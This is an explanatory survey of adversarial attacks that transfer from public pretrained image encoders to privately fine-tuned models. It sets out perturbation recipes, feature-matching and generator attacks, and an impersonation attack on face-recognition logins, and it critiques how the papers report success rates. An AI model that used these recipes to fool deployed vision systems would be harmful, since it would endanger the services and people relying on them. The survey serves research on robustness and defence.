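# Adversarial transfer from public pretrained encoders to the models fine-tuned from them

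## The setting and how transfer is measured

An image encoder is a neural network that turns a picture into a list of numbers, called a feature vector. Pictures with similar content get similar vectors, which makes an encoder a useful starting point for almost any image task. Most developers lack the data and computing power to train a good encoder, so they build on ones published by organisations that have both. *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) gives Google's SimCLR and Meta's MoCo as examples. *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks* (Silva, Becattini and Seidenari, 2025) describes CLIP, DINO and vision transformers as the base of many industrial applications, often with no further training of the encoder.

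Neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make the network give a wrong answer. Such changes are easiest to find with access to the network's weights. A company that builds on a public encoder can keep its own weights private, but anyone can download the original encoder. An attacker can compute the change on the public encoder and then try it on the private model. If the private model also gives a wrong answer, the attack has transferred.

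### Encoders, heads and ways to adapt them

An encoder f with weights θ passes an image x through a series of layers to produce a feature vector v = f_θ(x). In ViT-base, a mid-sized vision transformer that several of the studies attack, each layer outputs 197 tokens, each a vector of 768 numbers.

An encoder outputs only a feature vector, so a developer adds a head, a small layer or two that turns the vector into an answer. A linear head, the simplest kind, computes one weighted sum of the features for each class and outputs the class with the highest sum. The encoder and head together are the downstream model, and the job it does, such as telling apart traffic signs or breeds of dog, is the downstream task.

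Developers adapt an encoder to a new task in several ways. In linear probing, they freeze the encoder and train only the head. In full fine-tuning, they train every weight, which changes θ to a new θ′. Parameter-efficient methods fall between the two. LoRA freezes the pretrained weight matrices and learns an addition to those in the attention blocks, expressed as the product of two thin matrices. For a 768 × 768 weight matrix and a rank of 8, this means training about 12,000 new parameters instead of the roughly 590,000 original ones. AdaptFormer adds small trainable modules, called adapters, in parallel to the fully connected layers.

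Under linear probing, the victim uses the public encoder unchanged, so the attacker can compute the victim's feature vector exactly and only the head is unknown. After full fine-tuning, the features come from θ′, which the attacker has never seen, so whether a perturbation that damages the old features also damages the new ones has to be tested. LoRA and adapters keep all the old weights, but the parts they add can also change the features.

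### How to compute a perturbation

The perturbation, δ, is the change that the attacker adds to an image. A budget ε limits its size, so no pixel value may change by more than ε on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (full brightness). This is written ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. A common budget is 10/255, or about 0.039, which is ten of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary image file. *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations* (Ban and Dong, NeurIPS 2022) allowed 0.05, or nearly thirteen steps. This difference is one reason to be careful when comparing rates from different papers.

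The standard recipe for finding δ is projected gradient descent. Zheng, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream Transfer Attack*, use a version that needs only the encoder:

1. Add random noise to the image, within the budget.
2. Run the clean and the altered image through the encoder and measure how similar their features are at a chosen layer. The measure here is the cosine similarity of matching tokens, averaged over all tokens. It is 1 when the two sets of tokens point in the same directions.
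3. Compute the gradient of this similarity with respect to the altered image. For every pixel it shows which way to move to make the features more alike.
4. Move every pixel by a fixed step η the other way. Only the sign of the gradient counts, not its size.
5. Pull any pixel that has left the budget back to its edge, and return to step 2.

One round of steps 2 to 5 is, in a formula,

x′ₜ₊₁ = Clip[ x′ₜ − η · sign(∇L(x, x′ₜ)) ],

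where L is the similarity and Clip is the pull back to the edge. The procedure is short. Zheng and colleagues take 3 steps of 0.05 when they attack the first layer and 20 steps of 0.02 for deeper ones. A single step of 0.05 is larger than their whole budget of 10/255, so the clipping does a good deal of the work.

An ordinary attack on a classifier lowers the score of the correct class. The public encoder has no classes, so the attacker instead pushes an image's features away from their original values, hoping that this changes the fine-tuned model's answer. Zhou and colleagues plotted the features of attacked images and found two ways this can fail. Even a large perturbation may only move an image within the region of its own class. And an image that has left its class in the encoder's feature space may still be classified correctly after fine-tuning, because fine-tuning redraws the boundaries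 between classes.

The recipe above yields a sample-wise perturbation, computed afresh for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern that the attacker adds to every image, found by running a similar optimisation over a large collection of pictures. It is usually weaker, because one pattern has to work on every image within the same budget. However, the attacker can prepare it before the victim has trained the downstream model, and applying it requires only one addition. A compromise is to train a second network, a generator, that takes an image and outputs a perturbation made for it. Lei, Yang and colleagues (2026) chose this design in *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* because they considered images too varied for one shared pattern to control them all. Some attackers instead use a patch, a small square (3% of the image in the experiments of Zhou and colleagues) with no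 limit on how far its pixels may change. A patch is plainly visible, so its success rates are not directly comparable with those of faint perturbations.

### What the attacker holds

In the threat model common to this research, the attacker has the public weights θ but neither the downstream weights θ′ nor the head. Lei, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders*, also specify a defender who had no part in the pretraining and does not know what data it used, but has the released encoder and complete control over the fine-tuning. Ban and Dong call the attacker's position "quasi-black-box". Zhou, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Securely Fine-tuning Pre-trained Encoders Against Adversarial Examples*, call the attack "quasi-white-box" when most of the network stays frozen.

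Most of the experiments also assume that the attacker knows which public encoder the victim model was fine-tuned from, though a company does not have to disclose this.

Attackers also differ in the images they have. Zheng and colleagues give the attacker the same test images that the downstream model will receive, which makes sample-wise perturbations possible. This assumption is fairly realistic, since anyone who submits a picture to an online service has that picture. Ban and Dong's attacker has no images from the downstream task but uses the pretraining data, in their case ImageNet, to craft a universal perturbation. Zhou and colleagues' 2023 paper assumes an attacker whose only images are surrogates unrelated to both the pretraining data and the downstream task. Their 2024 paper adds an attacker who has neither the encoder nor its pretraining data and must craft the perturbation on a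 different encoder.

The experiments do not always follow the threat model, which assumes that the attacker has neither the pretraining data nor the downstream data. The 2023 study by Zhou and colleagues covers sixteen combinations of two pretraining datasets, two surrogate datasets and four downstream datasets. In ten of these, the surrogate images come from the pretraining or downstream dataset.

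Attacks work better when the attacker has the pretraining data. For encoders pretrained on ImageNet, with STL10 (a set of ten everyday object classes) as the downstream task, a universal perturbation crafted on surrogate images from CIFAR10, a different ten-class set, has an average success rate of 56.7% over fourteen pretraining methods. The average rises to 64.3% when the attacker crafts the perturbation on ImageNet itself. Access to the pretraining data can also change which attack performs best. Zhou and colleagues found in 2024 that Ban and Dong's attack did best overall when the attacker had the pretraining data, and that their own earlier attack did best when the attacker did not.

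Finally, the attacks differ in their goal. Nearly all are untargeted, meaning that any wrong answer counts as a success. A targeted attack has to produce one particular answer, which is difficult when the attacker doesn't know what answers the downstream model can give. Lei and colleagues get around this by having the attacker choose a picture, which they call a threat image, and training a generator to give every other picture the same features. The downstream model should then give the attacked pictures the same label as the threat image.

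### Counting successes

In the two papers with the most results on fine-tuned models, by Ban and Dong and later by Zheng and colleagues, "attack success rate" means the error rate over the whole test set with the perturbation applied. It therefore includes every image the model already got wrong, not just those on which the attack had an effect.

Suppose a model classifies 88 of 100 clean images correctly, and under attack it errs on 60. The published success rate is 60%. But 12 of those errors may have nothing to do with the attack. If all 12 persist, the attack broke 48 of the 88 correct answers, or 54.5%. The general correction needs only two accuracies:

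share of correct answers broken = (clean accuracy − accuracy under attack) / clean accuracy.

In the example this is (88 − 40) / 88. The result is a lower bound on the share of correct answers the attack broke, because a perturbation can also turn a wrong answer into a right one by accident. Had the attack repaired all 12 old errors, it would have broken 60 of 88 correct answers, or 68.2%. Repairs on that scale are very unlikely, but ruling them out would require an image-by-image count rather than two averages.

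The correction is small for an accurate model. Ban and Dong report an STL10 model with 95.38% accuracy on clean images and 55.02% under attack. Its error rate under attack is 45.0%, and the corrected figure is 42.3%. For a weak model, the correction can remove most of the result. Zheng and colleagues say their downstream models "all perform well on the clean datasets", but one of them, an encoder pretrained with MAE and fully fine-tuned to recognise aircraft, has a clean accuracy of 48.24%. An attack that did nothing would score 51.76% against it under the published definition.

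The next table applies the correction to five tasks from Zheng and colleagues. The encoder is a ViT-base pretrained with AugReg, a supervised method, and adapted with LoRA. The attack is their rerun of Ban and Dong's universal perturbation.

| Downstream task | Clean accuracy (%) | Published success rate (%) | Correct answers broken, at least (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft (FGVC) | 55.90 | 65.28 | 37.9 |
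| Textures (DTD) | 69.46 | 54.30 | 34.2 |
| Food | 86.14 | 53.65 | 46.2 |
| CIFAR100 | 87.40 | 43.87 | 35.8 |
| Pets | 92.12 | 19.92 | 13.1 |

Aircraft recognition is by far the most vulnerable task by the published rate, but food recognition is the most vulnerable after the correction. Textures and food look equally vulnerable in the third column but differ by twelve points in the fourth. Any claim that one kind of task inherits more weakness than another therefore has to hold after the correction.

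In their 2024 paper, Zhou and colleagues instead define success as the share of images whose predicted label changes under attack. This rate has the advantage of being zero when there is no attack, but it also counts images that go from one wrong label to another or from wrong to right. One of their models, trained to resist attacks, has 77.84% accuracy on clean images and 75.92% on attacked ones. The attack's success rate against this model is 12.71% by their definition, 24.1% by Ban and Dong's, and 2.5% if measured as the relative drop in accuracy. The attack must have broken at least 2.5% of the model's correct answers and, given the number of changed labels, at most about 9.4%.

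Other papers are less clear about what they measure. Ban and Dong define the attacker's goal by the number of changed predictions but report errors in their results. Zhou and colleagues (2023) refer to an attack success rate without defining it. For targeted attacks, Lei and colleagues report the targeted fooling rate, which is the share of attacked images that receive the threat image's label, alongside the remaining accuracy. For tasks without a single right label, such as object detection or image retrieval, researchers report the drop in the task's usual score.

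### The collapse level

The error rate also has a problem at the top of its scale. If an attack damages the features so badly that the model gives the same answer for every image, that answer is still right for one image in k on a balanced test set with k classes. The error rate is therefore 1 − 1/k, which is 90% for 10 classes, 97.3% for 37, and 99% for 100. Random guessing gives the same rate on average. Once the answers no longer depend on the image, distorting the features further does not change the error rate.

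In several runs of the targeted attack by Lei and colleagues, the model gave every attacked image the same label. Accuracy fell to 10.21% on CIFAR10 and 9.99% on STL10, close to the expected 10%. It fell to 6.48% on ANIMALS10 because class sizes differ in that set and the label belonged to a small class. When a test set is unbalanced, the accuracy after such a collapse therefore depends on which label the model gives.

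Many published rates are at this level. Ban and Dong report an average of 95.30% over ten tasks for a vision transformer pretrained with MAE, which they describe as close to random outputs. With balanced classes, total collapse on those ten tasks would average about 96%. Zheng and colleagues tested their own attack and Ban and Dong's against MAE encoders under three fine-tuning methods, and all six averages fall between 94.7% and 95.6%. On the food task, which has 101 classes, four of the six rates are 99.01%, which is 1 − 1/101 to two decimal places. The small differences between these rates are not a sound basis for ranking the attacks or the fine-tuning methods. Comparing them would require a smaller budget, at which the models still get some images right.

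Rates above the collapse level are informative. Zheng and colleagues' own attack reaches 93.69% on CIFAR10 against a LoRA model with AugReg pretraining. A model that ignored the image would be wrong 90% of the time, so this attack must be steering images away from their correct class.

The collapse level can also be used to check published tables. For the MAE encoder, Ban and Dong report error rates of 98.96% on STL10 and 99.43% on CIFAR10. Both datasets have ten classes, so the model would be right about 1% of the time, while random guessing would be right 10% of the time. The same row gives 90.00% for Pets, which has 37 classes, and 97.27% for CIFAR100. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the attack on a fully fine-tuned MAE encoder, they got 89.98% on CIFAR10, 98.69% on CIFAR100 and 97.02% on Pets, all close to the collapse level for those datasets. The column headings in Ban and Dong's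 table are probably out of order. This would not affect their average over the ten tasks, but the figures for individual datasets are unreliable.

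## Attacks on features when the backbone stays frozen

When the encoder stays frozen, the head is the only part of the model the attacker doesn't know. For a linear head, a short derivation shows when a shift in the features changes the prediction.

### From a feature shift to a wrong answer

Let v be the features of a clean image. A linear head gives class k the score w_k·v + b_k, where w_k is the weight vector of that class and b_k is a constant called the bias. Suppose the model answers correctly with class y. Its margin over another class j is

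m = (w_y − w_j)·v + (b_y − b_j),

which is positive for every j. The perturbation moves the features from v to v + D. The biases stay the same and each score changes by w_k·D, so the new margin is m − (w_j − w_y)·D. Class j overtakes class y when

(w_j − w_y)·D > m.

No later layer stands between the features and the scores, so nothing can dampen the shift on its way to the output.

For example, an encoder with only two features might map an image to v = (2, 1). The attacker finds a perturbation that shifts the features by D = (−1.5, 0.5), to (0.5, 1.5). One company has trained a head with weights (1, 0) for the correct class and (0, 1) for the other, and no biases. The clean scores are 2 and 1, so the margin is 1. The perturbation changes the difference between the scores by (w_j − w_y)·D = (−1, 1)·(−1.5, 0.5) = 2, which exceeds the margin. The scores become 0.5 and 1.5, and the model gives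 the wrong answer.

Another company uses the same encoder for a different task, and its head has weights (1, 1) for the correct class and (1, −1) for the other. The clean scores are 3 and 1, so the margin is 2. Since (w_j − w_y)·D = (0, −2)·(−1.5, 0.5) = −1, the perturbation increases the margin to 3. The perturbation that caused the first company's model to misclassify the input therefore raises this model's confidence in the correct class.

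Only the part of D that lies along differences between class weights can change the prediction. ResNet18, a small convolutional network that several of the studies below attack, outputs 512 features, and a ten-class head compares its classes along at most nine directions in that feature space. If D pointed in a random direction, less than 2% of its squared length would lie along those nine on average. Real attacks are far more effective than this suggests, probably because useful heads and effective perturbations both rely on the directions in which an encoder's features vary most.

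The condition also guarantees that any shift shorter than m / ‖w_j − w_y‖ for every j leaves the answer unchanged, since (w_j − w_y)·D can't exceed the product of the two vectors' lengths. *On Transfer of Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Downstream Tasks* (2022) formally analyses how much of an encoder's robustness a linear head keeps, and gives a reason why penalising large weights during linear probing helps. The analysis concerns the gap in loss between clean and attacked images. But the size of the weights alone doesn't affect whether the answer changes, because halving every weight and bias halves both sides of the condition. A penalty can prevent flips only if it changes the directions of the learned weights.

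An attacker can try to match the image's features to those of an image from another class, rather than making D large and hoping that enough of it falls in a harmful direction. If the features match, the head gives both images the same output, whatever its weights are.

### Copying the features of another image

*With Great Training Comes Great Vulnerability* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2018) presents an attack based on feature matching. The attacker has the public model, a source image and one image of the class that the source should pass for, such as a photo of the person to impersonate, but not the victim's new layers or training data. In the main experiments, the attacker also knows which public model the victim started from and how many of its layers stayed frozen.

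The attack changes the source image to minimize the Euclidean distance between its activations at a chosen layer and those of the target image. If the match at a frozen layer is perfect, every later layer receives the same input for both images, so the outputs are identical. The limit on the perturbation makes a perfect match unlikely, so the attacked image has features v_t + r, where v_t is the target image's feature vector and r is the remaining error. The condition derived above applies with r in place of D. The attack succeeds unless r has both the size and the direction needed to overcome the target image's margin.

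Wang and colleagues limited the perturbation with DSSIM, a measure of visible structural difference that runs from 0 for identical images to 1. Their budget for faces was 0.003, which has no direct equivalent in ε. Attacking one pair of images took about two minutes on a single graphics card. They attacked only images that the downstream model had classified correctly, so their success rates exclude errors the model made without an attack.

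| Task | Layers frozen | Targeted success (%) | Untargeted success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faces (65 people) | 15 of 16 | 92.6 | 100 |
| Irises (1,000 people) | 15 of 16 | 95.9 | 100 |
| Traffic signs (43 types) | 10 of 16 | 43.7 | 95.35 |
| Flowers (102 types) | 0 of 50 | 1.1 | 37.25 |

The rates fall as fewer layers stay frozen, but the four tasks also differ in their images, budgets and, in part, public models. A further experiment helps to separate these factors by using the same set of 102 flower types with a VGG16 network frozen up to its last layer. The attack succeeded 99.4% of the time. This network differs from the 50-layer one in the table, but the result shows that the flower images themselves are no harder to attack.

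The untargeted rate for irises is weak evidence of feature copying because the iris model is fragile in general. Randomly blanking 2% of the pixels cut its accuracy from 88.27% to 51.93%.

Targeted success also depends on which layer the attacker matches. On faces, it was at least 88.4% for layer 13 and deeper, but only 1.2% at layer 10. In principle, a perfect match at layer 10 would work just as well, since that layer was frozen too. Wang and colleagues attribute the failure to early layers representing mainly lines and edges, which are hard to imitate without visibly changing the picture.

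They also attacked the public model's own classifier with a standard method and passed the resulting images to the downstream models. Fewer than 0.3% of these images caused an error. The standard method searches for the smallest change that crosses a boundary of the public classifier, so the resulting D is just large enough to cross that boundary. It may not be enough to change the output of the downstream head, which has different weights.

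The linear head also let Wang and colleagues identify which public model a victim uses. For each candidate, they crafted images whose features in that model are all zero. If the victim uses this model, the term w_k·v vanishes and only the biases remain. In trained heads the biases were nearly equal, so the victim gives all classes almost the same score. Wang and colleagues measured the inequality of the output with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all classes score the same and close to 1 when one class has nearly the whole score. Across seven candidate models, the correct one always gave a value of 0.058 or less and the wrong ones gave at least 0.443. The test fails if the victim has retrained deeper layers, as in the traffic-sign and flower models, where the coefficient never fell below 0.839.

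To see whether ordinary developers were exposed, Wang and colleagues followed the tutorials of three machine-learning platforms and attacked the resulting models. Google's tutorial froze everything except the last layer by default, and the attack succeeded 96.5% of the time with a budget of 0.001. With PyTorch's tutorial, which trains a model to tell ants from bees, the attack succeeded 88.0% of the time when the encoder was frozen and 87.4% after full fine-tuning. They attribute the 87.4% to a short training run that barely changed the weights. Both PyTorch figures come from a two-class task, where random answers would count as successful attacks half the time.

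In a last experiment, the face model was retrained with an extra loss term that pushed its features away from those of the public model. Targeted success fell from 92.6% to 30.87%, and clean accuracy fell by about three points. Untargeted success fell only to 91.45%. Most attacked images no longer landed close enough to the target's features to be classified as the target, but most were still misclassified.

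### Attacks without a picture of the target class

Feature matching requires at least one image from a class the victim model recognises. *A Target-Agnostic Attack on Deep Models* (Rezaei and Liu, 2019) considers a face-recognition login where the attacker has no such image. The attacker knows only the public encoder and wants an image that the system will accept as one of its enrolled users, no matter which.

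One attack searches for images that drive a single feature to a very high value, 1,000 in the experiments, and hold all the others at zero. The score of each class is then about 1,000 times its weight for that feature. If the two highest weights are 0.03 and 0.01, the scores differ by 20, and the softmax function, which turns scores into probabilities, assigns the leading class more than 99.9999%. In ordinary photos, the largest feature averaged about 24, which with the same weights gives a difference of about 0.5 and a probability of only 62%. The attacker doesn't need to know which class has the highest weight, since any accepted identity will do.

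Rezaei and Liu tested this attack on VGG-Face, a public face-recognition network with 4,096 features at the relevant layer. When the fine-tuned model recognized five people, 87.82% of the crafted images triggered some identity with at least 99% confidence, compared with 12.60% of random photos of strangers. Triggering all five identities took about 48 attempts on average. With twenty people, the rate for crafted images was 79.16%. The rate was still 85.67% when the head had three new layers instead of one, so the attack doesn't depend on the head being strictly linear. Adding a "none of these" class to the model stopped all the random photos but let 78.24% of the crafted images through.

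The search can start from a blank image and has no limit on pixel changes, so the result need not resemble a face. The attack also relies on feature values far larger than those in natural photos. The largest value that Rezaei and Liu observed in a natural photo was 47.22, and when they capped the crafted feature at 50, the success rate fell to 0.0007%. With a cap of 200, it was still only 0.27%. A victim could therefore stop this attack by rejecting images with extreme feature values, although this might also reject some genuine photos.

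Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020), in *Headless Horseman*, returned to faint perturbations. They first measured how much an attacker loses by ignoring the head. In this experiment the attacker has the victim's dataset, CIFAR10, and a separately trained ResNet18. The attack uses the distance from an image's features to the average features of each class instead of the scores from the ResNet18's head. At a budget of 8/255, the victim's accuracy fell to 10.57%, compared with 11.01% for an ordinary attack that used the head. Both figures are close to the collapse level for ten classes, so they are weak evidence about which attack is better. At 4/255, using the head helped the attack very little, with accuracies of 37.64% without it and 35.24% with it.

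Their second attack needs no information about the victim's classes, not even how many there are. The attacker uses the public encoder and the ImageNet classifier that comes with it to push each image toward an ImageNet class other than the classifier's top prediction. The victim had frozen the encoder and trained a linear head for CIFAR10. After 80 steps at 8/255, the victim's error rate rose from 22.10% to 66.19%, so the attack made at least 56.6% of its correct answers wrong.

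But random noise of the same magnitude raised the error rate to 44.38%, so about half of the increase requires no knowledge of the encoder. This victim was already sensitive to noise, perhaps because its small input images were enlarged to fit the encoder. Abdelkader and colleagues also describe the victim as a ResNet50 and then refer to "the same" encoder as a ResNet18, so the two networks may have differed. If they did, the attack was harder than the setting suggests.

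This result seems to contradict the rate of under 0.3% that Wang and colleagues found when they attacked the public model's own classifier. The size of the shift probably explains the difference. Wang and colleagues stopped at the smallest change that fooled the public classifier, while Abdelkader and colleagues kept pushing for up to 80 steps within a fixed budget. Abdelkader and colleagues also found that pushing toward classes that already had a high predicted probability transferred better than pushing toward improbable ones.

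### One pattern for every image

All these attacks compute a new image each time. Zhou and colleagues designed AdvEncoder, their 2023 attack, to produce a universal perturbation or patch. A generator network receives a fixed list of 100 random numbers and outputs the pattern. Because the input never changes, neither does the output once training has ended. During training, the attacker adds the current pattern to a batch of surrogate images, runs them through the public encoder and adjusts the generator to minimise

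L = L_adv + 5·L_hfc + L_q.

The first term measures feature distance. For an image with clean features v and attacked features v′, it is

L_adv = log [ exp(S(v′, v)/τ) / Σ_j exp(S(v′, v_j)/τ) ],

where S is cosine similarity, the v_j are the features of other images and τ is a constant that sets how sharply the loss reacts to differences. The term is low when the attacked image is less similar to its own original than to other images. Contrastive pretraining uses the same formula in the opposite direction, to pull two views of one picture together.

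The second term, L_hfc = −‖H(x′) − H(x)‖, rewards changes to the fine detail of the image, which a filter H extracts. Zhou and colleagues included it because neural networks rely heavily on texture. The third term, L_q = ‖x′ − x‖, penalises the overall size of the change. If H passes fine detail unchanged and removes everything else, a perturbation made purely of fine detail with length s contributes −5s + s = −4s to the loss, while a smooth one of the same length contributes +s. The size penalty therefore discourages smooth changes, but only the clipping to ε = 10/255 after each step limits the size of fine ones.

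Zhou and colleagues compared AdvEncoder with earlier universal attacks on six encoders that other researchers had pretrained on ImageNet. The downstream dataset was STL10, and the attacker had only CIFAR10 images. The next table gives the average over the six encoders.

| Attack | Average success rate on STL10 (%) |
|---|---|
| NAG (generator) | 15.3 |
| UPGD | 19.6 |
| Ban and Dong, weakest of three versions | 32.1 |
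| Ban and Dong, strongest of three versions | 42.3 |
| UAP, the original universal perturbation | 45.8 |
| SSP | 48.7 |
| FFF | 48.8 |
| AdvEncoder, perturbation | 56.3 |
| UA-PAT, an earlier patch attack | 53.0 |
| AdvEncoder, patch | 88.2 |

This undefined success rate is probably the share of predictions that the attack changes, which matches the attacker's goal as Zhou and colleagues state it. It can't be the error rate under attack, because the six downstream models misclassify about 35% of clean STL10 images, and the table would then mean that attacking them with NAG or UPGD makes them much more accurate.

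The AdvEncoder perturbation beats the best earlier one by 7.5 points on average. It leads the strongest earlier attack by 14.6 points on the DINO encoder, but by only about 2.3 on SimCLR and MoCo v2+. The attacks were also not tested under equal conditions. Most of the older ones need a classifier, so Zhou and colleagues gave them the encoder with a head trained on the pretraining data. The head provides extra information, but it also directs the attack at class boundaries that the victim doesn't have. Ban and Dong's attack normally uses the pretraining data, but here it was given CIFAR10 instead.

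The patch is much stronger, with a rate between 82% and 91% on every encoder, around the collapse level for ten classes. This fits a plot by Zhou and colleagues in which the features of images with the AdvEncoder perturbation gathered in one cluster, away from all clean images. A linear head will usually give most of such a cluster the same label.

They also tested image retrieval, which compares features directly and has no head to train. A feature shift can still do serious damage without a class boundary. In a search for traffic signs, retrieval precision fell from 84–94% to 31–46% with the perturbation and to 10–14% with the patch.

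AdvEncoder's results also vary with the pretraining method, and Zhou and colleagues tested the attack after full fine-tuning and across encoders as well.

### Pulling every image toward a chosen one

Lei and colleagues combined the feature matching of Wang and colleagues with a trained generator. Their Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack fixes one threat image x_t and trains the generator to minimise

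L = 2·‖f_θ(x′) − f_θ(x_t)‖ + ‖x′ − x‖,

where the second term keeps the attacked image x′ close to its original. Once trained, the generator needs only a single pass per image, whereas the 2018 attack needed 2,000 optimisation steps.

A targeted attack of this kind has to shift each image's features differently, because moving features v to v_t requires a shift of D = v_t − v. Lei and colleagues tested a single shared pattern against seven encoders, using ANIMALS10, a dataset of ten kinds of animal, as the attacker's data. The pattern produced the chosen label for 34.94% of CIFAR10 images, 76.08% of STL10 images and 9.13% of ANIMALS10 images, while the generator exceeded 99.9% on all three. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of sharing, because Lei and colleagues optimised the shared pattern directly, without a generator.

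The results also depended on the distance used in the loss. With Euclidean distance, the targeted rate on CIFAR10 was close to 100% for six encoders. With cosine similarity, which compares only directions, it was 100% for three of them, 10.92% for one and zero for two. Lei and colleagues suggest that cosine similarity misses changes in the length of the features. For a linear head, length matters mainly because the biases determine the prediction when features are very short, even if they point in the right direction, much as in the test that Wang and colleagues used to identify public models. Failure to align the directions would also explain the zero rates.

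The main results cover ten encoders, all frozen ResNet18 networks pretrained on CIFAR10. The table gives the average share of attacked images that received the threat image's label.

| Attacker's images | CIFAR10 task (%) | STL10 task (%) | ANIMALS10 task (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR10 | 100.00 | 93.35 | 60.83 |
| STL10 | 99.31 | 94.79 | 88.63 |
| ANIMALS10 | 99.43 | 95.43 | 97.74 |

When the attacker trains the generator on CIFAR10, the attack reaches 93.35% on STL10 but only 60.83% on ANIMALS10. Training the generator on ANIMALS10 instead, with nothing else changed, raises the ANIMALS10 rate to 97.74%, so the ANIMALS10 models are not especially resistant. The first generator had learned to transform pictures like those in CIFAR10 and often missed the target on other kinds of pictures. Even an attacker who knows the encoder exactly, as this one does, therefore needs images similar to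 the ones the victim will receive in order to control the answer reliably.

It is less clear what "similar" means here. CIFAR10 and STL10 share nine of their ten classes, yet training the generator on STL10 instead of CIFAR10 raises the rate on ANIMALS10 by 28 points. The subject matter probably doesn't explain this increase, but image detail might, because STL10 pictures are three times as wide and high. However, when Lei and colleagues attacked a vision transformer, the same switch raised the rate on ANIMALS10 only from 52.53% to 56.03%, while training the generator on ANIMALS10 itself raised it to 86.73%.

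The average of 60.83% also covers a wide range across encoders, from 21.20% for MoCo v3 to 98.25% for SupCon. An attack with a low targeted rate can still cause many errors. On ANIMALS10, the MoCo v2+ model gave 26.72% of the attacked images the chosen label and classified only 14.42% correctly, so at least 58% received some other wrong label. The attack had moved the features far from where they started without reaching the target, as with the retrained face model of Wang and colleagues.

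The choice of threat image made some difference. Against one encoder, nine further threat images gave average targeted rates between 83.69% and 100%.

Lei and colleagues say that they clip each perturbation to a limit ε but give no value for it. Their comparison of settings suggests that the limit was loose. Removing the second term of the loss made the attacked images visibly different from the originals, and raising the weight of the first term from 2 to 5 made the perturbations noticeable. A tight limit such as 10/255 would have kept the perturbations faint in both cases. Their attack outperformed AdvEncoder and four other methods in their comparison, but without the value of ε we cannot tell how much of the lead comes from the method and how much from larger changes to the images.

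## What survives full fine-tuning

After full fine-tuning, the attacker can no longer compute the victim's features. In recent papers, researchers still expect attacks crafted on the public encoder to work. Two papers by Lei and colleagues, one on a targeted attack and one on a defence, include persistence after fine-tuning in their threat models. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports that shared pretraining had a strong effect on transfer between detectors later fine-tuned. How much of an attack survives depends on how fine-tuning changes the encoder's response to the perturbation.

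### When the weights move

The Jacobian J_θ(x) of an encoder is a table of slopes: for each feature and each pixel, it gives the rate at which the feature changes as the pixel changes. For a small perturbation δ, the feature shift is approximately

D ≈ J_θ(x)·δ.

Fine-tuning replaces θ with θ′, and the same perturbation now causes the shift

D′ ≈ J_θ′(x)·δ = D + [J_θ′(x) − J_θ(x)]·δ.

The victim's shift is therefore the one the attacker computed plus an error term. If the error is small compared with D, the perturbation still moves the features in the intended direction. The perturbation must then overcome the margin of the victim's head, as it must with a frozen encoder.

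How much of an attack's effect survives fine-tuning depends on the direction of the weight change as well as its size. For example, if an encoder has two input pixels and one feature with weights (3, −1), the perturbation (0.05, −0.05) shifts the feature by 0.20. If fine-tuning adds (2, 2) to the weights, they become (5, 1) and the shift is still 0.20. If it adds (−2, 2), they become (1, 1) and the shift is zero. Both changes have the same length, but only the second removes the attack's effect. Ordinary fine-tuning uses clean images, so it does not specifically favour changes of the second kind.

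In a deep encoder, the Jacobian is a product with one factor per layer, J = J_L ⋯ J₂J₁. If fine-tuning hardly changes the first layer, J₁δ hardly changes either, and the second layer receives almost the same distorted input as it did in the pretrained encoder. An attack that depends on the details of a late layer can be affected by changes in every factor up to that layer. This argument favours attacks on early layers, but it is approximate, because a perturbation of 0.05 can switch many units of the network on or off, and a Jacobian computed at the clean image doesn't account for this switching.

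*Data-Free Adversarial Perturbations for Practical Black-Box Attack* (2020) relied on a simpler assumption, that each class score of a fine-tuned model may be a weighted sum of the pretrained model's scores. The fine-tuned model would then be a linear head on the pretrained model's outputs, and the analysis of frozen encoders would apply unchanged. After full fine-tuning, the assumption can hold only approximately.

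Ban and Dong compared the pretrained and fine-tuned weights of two SimCLRv2 ResNets and an MAE vision transformer, and found larger changes in higher layers. They measured the change with the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared weight changes, which also grows with the number of weights. In a standard ResNet-50, the first convolution has 9,408 weights and the last stage has about 15 million, so if every weight moved by the same amount, the norm for the last stage would be about 40 times as large. The transformer is better evidence because its blocks are all the same size. Even there, the norm measures only how far the weights moved, and the two-pixel example shows that this does not determine whether an attack survives.

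### Inflating the first layer

From this measurement, Ban and Dong concluded that an attacker should damage the early layers. Their Low-Level Layer Lifting Attack (L4A) looks for one universal perturbation that makes the activations of the first layer as large as possible. It minimises

L_base = −E ‖f¹_θ(x + δ)‖²,

where f¹_θ is the output of the first layer and E is the average over ImageNet images. The loss contains no labels and no comparison with the clean features.

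Leaving out the layer's nonlinearity and writing W for its weights, the quantity inside the average is

‖W(x + δ)‖² = ‖Wx‖² + 2(Wx)·(Wδ) + ‖Wδ‖².

The attacker can't influence the first term. The second, averaged over many images, depends on the images only through their average, and the third doesn't depend on them. The search therefore drives δ mainly toward the patterns that the first layer amplifies most. A larger Wδ also helps the attack survive fine-tuning, because a given change in W can cancel only a smaller share of it.

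Ban and Dong illustrate the effect with a model fine-tuned on cars. On a clean photo, its feature map responds to parts such as tyres and lamps. Adding the perturbation raises activations across the whole map, which masks these responses.

A second version of the attack adds the next layer to the loss, with a weight λ:

L_fuse = −E [ ‖f¹_θ(x + δ)‖² + λ‖f²_θ(x + δ)‖² ].

A third version returns to a single layer and adds images made of pure noise. Datasets differ in average brightness and contrast, so a perturbation tuned to ImageNet may fit ImageNet's statistics too closely. For each noise image n, the attacker draws a mean between 0.4 and 0.6 and a standard deviation between 0.05 and 0.1, then samples the pixels from a normal distribution with those values. The loss becomes

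L_ugs = −E [ ‖f¹_θ(x + δ)‖² + λ‖f¹_θ(n + δ)‖² ].

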